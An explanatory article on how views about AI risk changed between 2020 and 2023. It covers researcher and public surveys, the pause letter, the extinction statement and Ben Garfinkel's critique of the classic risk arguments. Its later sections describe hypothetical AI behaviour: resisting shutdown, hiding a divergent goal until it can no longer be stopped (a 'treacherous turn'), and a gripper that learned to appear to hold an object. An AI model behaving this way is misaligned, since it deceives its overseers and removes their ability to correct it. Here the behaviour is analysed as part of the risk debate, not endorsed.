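# Whether concern about AI risk is too high or too low, and how the answers changed from 2020 to 2023

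## What it means to say that concern about AI risk is too high or too low

In the narrow sense, AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Writers on the subject usually have one of two routes in mind. People might use a very capable system as a weapon, for example to design a virus deadlier than smallpox. Or developers, without intending harm, might build systems that surpass humans at most tasks, pursue goals that differ from what their makers wanted, and can no longer be corrected. The term also has a wide sense, which includes biased decisions, surveillance, false information and lost jobs. People often switch between the two senses without saying so.

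Advanced AI has never caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past cases, and informed people disagree widely about it. Many commentators also think that some other group worries too much or too little, and offer an explanation of how that group went wrong. In 2020, part of this argument took place within the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers whose main worry is catastrophe from advanced AI. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) presents the views of an Oxford researcher who thought the standard arguments were weak but AI safety work was worthwhile. By 2023, the argument had spread to newspapers and governments. Members of the AI ethics community, who work mainly on harms that AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions, had become prominent critics of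 the alarm about catastrophe.

### From GPT-3 to the Bletchley summit

Language models are central to this debate. They are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. This lets them answer questions and write essays and computer code.

- May 2020: the company OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while the next largest version in the same paper had 13 billion.
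- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5. It had a million users after five days, and analysts at the bank UBS put the figure for January 2023 at 100 million a month, according to HISTORY.com's editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announced GPT-4. In OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company reported a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.
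- 22 March 2023: this is the date on the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute. The press reported it a week later.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 1–2 November 2023: the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration.

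The signatories of the letter and the statement asked for quite different things. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted developers and independent experts to spend that time writing shared safety rules that outsiders could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Work on other AI systems could continue. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies; the total later reached 31,810. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had advised on the text, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where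 it also admitted that some early names were false. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* proposes no measures, so a person could consistently sign it and think the pause a bad idea. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. Bengio signed again, together with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

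### Four questions behind every verdict

"People worry too much about AI" is too vague to be true or false. To make it checkable, a speaker has to specify which people they mean, what those people worry about, how to measure the worry, and what standard to judge it by.

Start with the people. The public, machine-learning researchers, the AI safety community and governments are the groups that come up most often, and a verdict on one of them carries over to the others badly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70% thought that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does. About 55% of those who answered another question said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely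 or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The two groups of respondents were different random subsets. If both resemble the whole, though, the percentages have to overlap, and something like a quarter of the researchers or more must hold both views at once: society does too little, and many of the people who worry do so for bad reasons. (The definition of safety research was wide, so the 70% is no count of people who fear extinction.)

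In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the participants acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also discussed fairness, privacy and bias, but did not mention extinction. People can therefore quote the declaration to argue either that governments took AI risk seriously in 2023 or that they avoided the main issue.

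Whether concern is too high or too low also depends on what the concern is about. A person can misjudge what AI systems do now, how probable a catastrophe is, or when systems of a given level will exist. Estimates of the last kind are called timelines. A person can revise one of these judgments without revising the others. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast for when this would have a 50% chance of being true moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Over the same period, the median answer to a question about the probability of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, stayed at 5%. A researcher who said at the end of 2023 that the field had underestimated AI might therefore have meant that AI was advancing faster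 than expected, without thinking that catastrophe had become more likely.

Concern can mean a credence, which is the probability a person gives to a claim; worry, which depends on temperament and on how near the danger seems; or the attention and money that a group devotes to the problem. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults separate questions about their worry over AI's negative effects, the odds of extinction within 10 and within 50 years, a pause in research, and regulation. Answers to a single question that mixes these things are hard to interpret. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve, they conceded that a high rating could mean that a scenario was likely, that it would be disastrous, or both.

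Agreement with the extinction statement has the same weakness as a measure. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it. Among those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and others argued that different threats were more imminent. The second answer ranks dangers but doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks an AI catastrophe is.

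People who call concern about AI risk too high or too low most often leave out the standard they are judging it by. The actual outcome is little help as a standard. If a person gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and it never comes, that hardly shows that 5% was too high, because she already thought it probably wouldn't happen. A more usable standard is what a careful person could have concluded from the evidence at the time. The signatories of the extinction statement implied a comparison with other dangers. Economists have another standard, the balance of costs and benefits.

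Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life when they set safety policy. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person, which exceeds a year's output per head in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, if the spending worked perfectly. To allow for spending that works badly, Jones derives a formula:

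s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the best share of income to spend on prevention, and δ is the size of the risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life in units of one year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones sets it at 0.01, a deliberately low figure. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP. The calculation leaves out the interests of future generations, which would raise the number.

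Jones concludes that "we are very likely underinvesting". This conclusion depends heavily on η, for which he has a plausible guess but no measurement, and he grants that the best amount to spend may be zero where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Still, someone can think a catastrophe is very unlikely and argue, with sound calculations, that the world neglects it.

### A worked example

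Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years. She accepts Jones's formula and his values for the other terms. She also believes society spends 0.1% of GDP on prevention, a number invented for this example. By her standard, society should spend about eighteen times as much.

Daniel, an invented example, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 15%. He expects dangerous systems to take decades to arrive, so he puts the chance in the next ten years at only 1%. In polls, also invented, the typical member of the public puts that ten-year chance at 10%, which is ten times too high by Daniel's estimate.

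| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Own credence in a catastrophe | 1% in twenty years | 15% this century |
| Whose concern | society as a whole | the public |
| About what | the probability of catastrophe | timelines |
| Measured how | money | credence for the next ten years |
| Against what standard | costs and benefits | his reading of the evidence |
| Verdict | far too low | too high |

Ruth's probability is much lower than Daniel's. But if a journalist asked them whether people take AI risk too seriously, Ruth would say "no" and Daniel would say "yes", and the journalist might well call Ruth the alarmist. Their answers are compatible, because a society can spend too little on a danger while its members expect the danger too early. Daniel may even agree with Ruth about the spending.

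Different evidence would count against Ruth's and Daniel's verdicts. Ruth's would hold even if the probability were much lower than she assumes. With the other terms fixed, the risk would have to fall below about 0.06% before spending 0.1% of GDP was enough. An opponent would do better to challenge her assumption that money reduces the risk. The evidence against Daniel's verdict would be a forecast that dangerous AI systems will arrive sooner, or a better poll. A survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% would not refute either verdict.

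### Hype about ability and hype about danger

Hype consists of claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. Some are about what AI can do, as when a seller promises that a chatbot can replace a law firm's junior staff. Others are about its dangers, as when a commentator announces that the chatbot's successor will certainly end civilisation. People can test claims about what AI can do on an existing product. When OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam result, it also admitted that the model invents facts, makes reasoning errors and falls short of humans in many real-world situations, and users could check both the result and the admission. Claims about catastrophe mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, so a disappointing product is weak evidence against them.

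The two sorts of hype are nonetheless connected, because arguments for AI risk assume that the systems are, or will become, capable of enormous damage. A critic of the industry's promises can treat this premise in opposite ways.

Some critics of AI companies accept the companies' claims about how powerful their products are. If a company boasts that its software can persuade anyone of anything, such a critic scorns the promised benefits but warns that the software will take over voters' minds. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, calls this criti-hype. Other critics argue that the systems are much weaker than their sellers claim, and dismiss talk of extinction as more salesmanship. They risk what the AI researcher Samuel Bowman calls underclaiming, which means describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. Even if their low estimate of today's systems is correct,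 it doesn't settle what later systems will do.

The pause letter drew the charge that it was feeding AI hype. Staff at the Future of Life Institute replied that current systems already competed with humans at a wide variety of tasks, and that they knew of no natural barrier to systems that would match the best humans at almost everything. They added that they might be wrong. A reader could accept the claim about current systems without accepting the one about future systems, or the reverse.

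A person with a low opinion of AI's abilities can still worry about it. An unreliable system can do harm because an employer, a court or a hospital trusts it too much. Much of the AI ethics community's concern is about this kind of harm, and the more its members doubt sellers' claims, the more serious this danger looks. In its notes to the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to spread the fear of machines far cleverer than people.

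## How worried researchers and the public were, according to surveys

The research project AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers almost the same questions about advanced AI four times since 2016. The third round was the survey of 2,778 researchers mentioned above. Its median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparable is the figure people quote most often. Critics have attacked the method behind it, and Katja Grace, who leads the project, answers them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

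### Four rounds of one survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They gave probabilities to five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's name for machines that outdo human workers at every task. The median probability was 5% for the worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 20% for "extremely good".

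AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and reported it in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It kept almost all the old questions and added direct ones about extinction. In the general version, respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a second version, the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023, AI Impacts added a third version, which limited the general question to the next 100 years. Each respondent that year received one of the three versions at random, along with the older question about five outcomes.

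For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, every author it could reach from six publication venues. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, on its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth round and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

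| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2060 (first published as 2059) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The first row shows the estimated risk of an "extremely bad" outcome, and the other rows show answers to the general question about extinction or disempowerment.

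### What a median of 5% leaves out

By the autumn of 2023, researchers had seen a year of new chatbots, two famous open letters and the first government attempts to write rules for AI. Their timelines had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but shortened by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Their median estimate of the risk stayed the same over that last year.

A median is the middle answer, so it can stay the same while many other answers change. If five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 17%. If the two most worried researchers raise their answers to 50% and 90%, the mean increases to about 29%, but the median is still 5%.

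The real answers were spread about as widely. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question. For December 2024, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% on the general question, well above the median of 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents chose 10% or more, and 26% chose 25% or more.

The researchers' median stayed at 5% through the upheaval of 2023 but has since doubled to 10%. Opinion probably changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half of the respondents choose 10% or more. In 2023 the share who did so was already somewhere between 38% and 51%, so a modest shift in opinion could have caused the jump. The lower response rate in 2024 might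 also have changed the mix of respondents.

Many researchers have both high hopes and serious fears about AI. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could therefore accurately describe the same optimist as hopeful about AI or as believing there is a real chance of extinction.

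Respondents to smaller polls disagree similarly. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology answered between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

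Support for safety research and forecasts of AI timelines changed at different times. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in a similar survey, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. The share was 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. The 2021 paper, too, defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend.

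### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

The most common complaint is that too few people answered. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on a forum, one reader replied that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. If so, the worried minority would be overrepresented among respondents.

As precautions, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. To put the 15% response rate in context, AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

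The organisers also checked for bias by comparing the demographics of respondents with those of many people who had not responded. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also responded less often and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would have pushed the result down. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was again 5%.

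This second check is strong evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline number. It is weaker evidence about whether dismissive researchers stayed away. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts that it was so many. Even 10% would have had little effect on the median. Suppose a tenth of the 85% who didn't respond would all have answered 0%, while the others resembled the respondents. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%. If many more researchers declined because of their opinions, the true median could be lower, and demographic comparisons can't rule that out.

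For comparison, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that safety team members were overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders hold such views, but not how common those views are.

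Other critics object to the question itself, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their argument that such wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. The survey also tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents one of three versions of the question. The older question about five outcomes and these three versions gave medians of 5%, 5%, 10% and 5%.

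The 10% appears to belong to the version about loss of control. That is odd, because this version covers only some of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause apparently made the catastrophe seem more likely. Every version mentioned extinction or something as bad, so the test could not measure what researchers would say if nobody raised the subject.

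Respondents also had to answer with a percentage. Someone who thinks the danger is remote might write 5% without meaning one chance in twenty. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues first showed people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format.

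Grace gives three good reasons to doubt that the median of 5% is a simple error. It is hard to see why someone who thinks the risk is tiny would write 5% rather than 0% or 1%. Many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%, which can hardly all be mistaken ways of expressing a tiny number. And researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had more time to notice such a mistake, give similar or somewhat higher figures. But the 2023 survey did not include the "1 in X" format, so AI Impacts has not shown how the researchers it surveys would respond to it.

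Critics also suspect that the survey's funding and affiliation biased its results. Scientific American connected it with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent invitations under different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response, though she concedes this was not a careful experiment. The 2023 design did not test whether the funding had any influence, but an independent team could do so by putting the same questions to the same population. The closest thing to such a replication gives the critics some support. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues found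 a median of 2% on a similar but not identically worded question.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI researchers are not forecasters, and much of the evidence for it comes from the surveys themselves. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. The gap was larger between questions about tasks and occupations. Respondents asked when every occupation would become automatable gave a 50% date of 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In December 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it.

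The published dates also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that AI Impacts has to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

AI Impacts largely accepts this objection. It calls expert predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Its defence is that people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the surveys refute this claim even if every number in them is a poor forecast. That seems right. It also means that anyone who uses the 5% as a measurement of the danger is asking more of the survey than its organisers do. (Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, have given much lower figures.)

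### What researchers name when nobody mentions extinction

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, avoided suggesting answers by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. It sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, less than hype (5.1%).

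O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a correction to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. They strongly criticise the AI Impacts surveys, which they think treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point to AI Impacts' focus on existential risk.

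The criticism about diversity is only partly fair, since Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers along with the medians. The open question also limits what researchers can express, because it records what each person finds most worrying but not how worried they are about anything else. A researcher who names misinformation may also believe there is a 10% chance of extinction, so the 3.4% does not contradict a median of 5% or 10%.

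That share is small partly because of how the answers were coded. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Including them all brings the total to about 12%, which would put the group level with malicious use at the top of the list. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could have up to three codes and many of these people may not have had a catastrophe in mind.

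Grace, in turn, criticises the London survey for a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran it, report 7.6%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, because about 7.6% of the people invited started the questionnaire and about 4.3% were included in the analysis. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the comparable shares were 15% who gave any answer and 14% who reached the last question. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that their respondents probably selected themselves to some degree.

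The two surveys agree more than this dispute suggests. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked which scenarios over the next thirty years deserve substantial or extreme concern. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents chose the spread of false information, 77% large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% powerful AI with badly set goals. In this survey too, more respondents worried about misinformation than about a machine takeover, though they didn't regard a takeover as negligible.

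Expectations about progress strongly affect what researchers fear. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans in every area) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% and 10%, respectively. Much of the disagreement about which worry is excessive may therefore come from disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

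### Unease and fear of extinction among the public

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It reached 52% by August 2023, and was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

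Nearly all of the increase therefore came within eight months, between the two AI Impacts surveys, while the researchers' median risk estimate stayed at 5%. One possible explanation for the difference is that ChatGPT was bigger news to the public than to people who already worked on such systems. But the researchers also revised their timelines sharply, so the new systems must have surprised many of them too. The questions also measure different kinds of concern. Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, which can change as the technology becomes familiar or unwelcome, while AI Impacts asks how likely researchers think one extreme outcome is.

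Someone who dislikes automated customer service and has never thought about extinction can truthfully tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with members of the British public who chose from the same list of possible harms in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. Both groups had disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

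The two groups differed much more about benefits. Among the British public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers, and 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as precise, because their sample of researchers was global and the public sample was British. But Pew found a similar gap in the United States in 2025, when 56% of AI experts and only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

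Many people are pessimistic about AI while expecting relatively little of it. Portfolio cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting survey in which the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the forecasts. The public's median guess was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. The public's pessimism therefore does not seem to come from a higher opinion of the technology, but it makes sense if people think that they themselves will gain nothing.

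Pollsters who ask directly about extinction also find that many people consider it likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that humans would lose control of AI. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

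The 53% and the researchers' 5% or 10% do not show that the public is several times more frightened, because the 53% is a share of people and the researchers' figure is a probability. "Somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one respondent and 60% to another. Agreeing is also easy, and may express general distrust more than a considered belief about human extinction. The contrast with the open question put to researchers suggests that answers depend heavily on whether the pollster brings up the subject.

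Campaign groups have also commissioned polls. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory in which more than half of Americans were concerned about existential threats from AI. It also cites one by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI development. Both organisations want the public to take the danger seriously, so critics' doubts about AI Impacts apply to them at least as much. The AI Policy Institute's question also combines two policies, so someone who wants product standards but no slowdown could easily say yes.

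### Why a survey cannot settle whether the worry is justified

Even if every researcher answered and every question were clear, a survey would measure only how worried people are. Answers to the AI Impacts questions differ so much that, as Grace concedes, individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. A group's combined estimate can be more accurate than its members' estimates, but mainly when their errors are independent and cancel out. Researchers read the same papers and news, so they may well be wrong in the same direction.

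Researchers shortened their timelines between 2022 and 2023. They may have been too slow to see where language models were heading, and corrected themselves when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Or their first estimate may have been reasonable, and they may have overreacted to the excitement of 2023. The surveys would look the same in either case, so deciding between these explanations requires examining the reasons people gave for their views and comparing their expectations with what AI systems later did.

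## The argument inside the AI safety community that it had overrated the risk

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became interested in AI risk through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which initially convinced him that a single AI system might cause a catastrophe. When Lempel and colleagues at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he had come to think that the book's argument had serious gaps and that the AI safety community had accepted it with too little scrutiny. The interview appeared in July 2020. Soon afterwards, Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the recording was about a year old. He had therefore formed these views before OpenAI presented GPT-3.

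### The assumed jump in capability

The arguments that Garfinkel calls classic date mostly from the mid-2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed many of them in essays, and Bostrom's book gave the fullest version. They begin with an AI system that appears rather suddenly and is far more capable than any before it. The next premise is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Another is the instrumental convergence hypothesis, the claim that a system can usually achieve more, whatever its goal, if it gathers resources and stops people from switching it off. The conclusion is that the system will probably act against people, who will be unable to stop it.

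Garfinkel thought these arguments assumed a "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. AI has little effect on the world for years. Then, within a month or even a day, someone has a system that matches a human at nearly every mental task, and it soon improves itself far beyond human ability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had discussed the leap from human to superhuman level at length, but had said much less about why a human-level system would arrive without important forerunners.

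Garfinkel described one alternative in which AI systems master one task after another while individual systems gradually become more general. The first system that can do everything a person can would already be better than people at most things, and would exist alongside many other powerful systems. His colleague Eric Drexler had suggested that very general systems might never matter much, because specialised ones would do each job better.

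The speed of progress matters because people can learn from weaker systems. If progress is gradual, faulty designs should cause small accidents before they can cause large ones, and researchers and governments have time to respond. Garfinkel did not think gradual progress would solve the problem, since people saw climate change coming and still handle it badly. He also did not expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check. On the forum, he compared humans living among such systems to endangered gorillas, which shouldn't count on wars between human communities to protect them.

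The classic case for a sudden jump in AI capabilities relies on a program that rewrites its own code, becomes a better programmer and then rewrites its code again. Ben Garfinkel objected in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, that machine learning doesn't work this way. Developers improve a modern system by running a long training process on huge amounts of data and computing power. Better code makes that process more efficient but doesn't instantly make the system more capable. Garfinkel accepted that a jump might still happen for some other reason, but he thought the classic arguments gave little reason to expect one.

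### From most possible goals to probable ones

Garfinkel accepted that someone could, in principle, build a very capable system with terrible goals. He also did not much dispute that most possible goals would lead a capable system to harm people. But he objected to the conclusion that developers will therefore probably build a harmful system.

If each window on an airliner could be open or closed, nearly all possible airliners would have an open window. Passengers don't worry about this, because engineers don't choose designs at random. In the 2023 interview, Garfinkel gave an example closer to machine learning. Suppose a developer trains a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track, by giving it negative feedback whenever it stops anywhere else. If she added a million more branches beyond the fork, almost every possible destination would require the train to pass the stopping point,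 but the training would be no harder.

To predict what developers will build, we therefore need to know how they choose among the possibilities. Garfinkel also disputed the idea that researchers would first create a very intelligent system and then have to give it the right goal before some deadline. In machine learning, goals and abilities usually take shape together. If developers rewarded a cleaning robot only for reducing dust, he wrote on the forum, they would see it behave badly during training, probably even before it learned to operate doorknobs.

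Other researchers had recently proposed that harmful goals might survive training through a problem called mesa-optimisation. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control and sacrifice their lives for causes. Similarly, training might produce a system whose goal differs from the one its developers intended, even though both goals lead to the same behaviour during training. If such a system understood its situation, it might hide its goal until humans could no longer stop it, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

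Garfinkel admitted that he didn't fully understand this argument, and thought nobody had yet worked it out in enough detail. His main answer was again that progress would be gradual. Before any system deceived people well enough to cause a catastrophe, many others should have tried and failed. Researchers had already seen a robotic gripper learn to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. He added that children lie a lot before they get good at it. He agreed that this answer is weaker if AI advances faster.

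The window and train examples show that a trait shared by most possible systems isn't necessarily likely in the ones we build. They don't show that training will reliably produce good goals, and Garfinkel didn't claim they do. He compared the classic case for AI risk to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. Such flaws are a reason to stop treating the theorem as proven, but it could still be true.

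### A lower probability, but still too little research

Garfinkel told Lempel that the probability he gave to an existential accident, meaning one that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, had fallen by roughly a factor of ten. On the forum, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. A reader inferred that he had started at between 1% and 10%, and Garfinkel did not object. He was still worried because of a much simpler argument, which was that current systems have safety problems, future ones will probably be extremely powerful, and the danger may grow with their power.

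He still wanted the field to expand, because he thought society as a whole was obviously spending too little on it. He pointed out that more money had gone into making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* than into all research ever done on AI safety and governance for the sake of the long-term future. But he questioned how the effective altruism movement ranked AI against other serious dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and he was uncomfortable with urging someone interested in biology to switch to AI.

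In the 2023 interview, he said that for about six months he had been giving his own estimate for the century as a low to mid single-digit percentage. That was several times higher than his 2020 estimate and reversed most of the tenfold drop, bringing him close to where he had apparently started. He warned that his method for reaching such numbers was not solid, so the difference may not mean much. He still thought that the typical person in the field gave too high a probability.

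By then, he considered several other lasting harms more likely than a catastrophe from unsafe AI. For example, he gave a more than 10% chance that automated law enforcement and the declining value of human labour would damage democracy. He still thought that people who care about the long term should focus on unsafe AI, because he could see how more safety research might prevent a catastrophe but had no similar account of how to prevent the other harms.

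### How an unchecked argument could spread

Lempel wondered why he had never noticed these gaps himself, although many people had changed their careers because of the book. He suggested an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because each person relies on others' apparent confidence instead of checking the argument. Garfinkel agreed that people had seen how many others accepted the arguments and assumed that someone must have vetted them.

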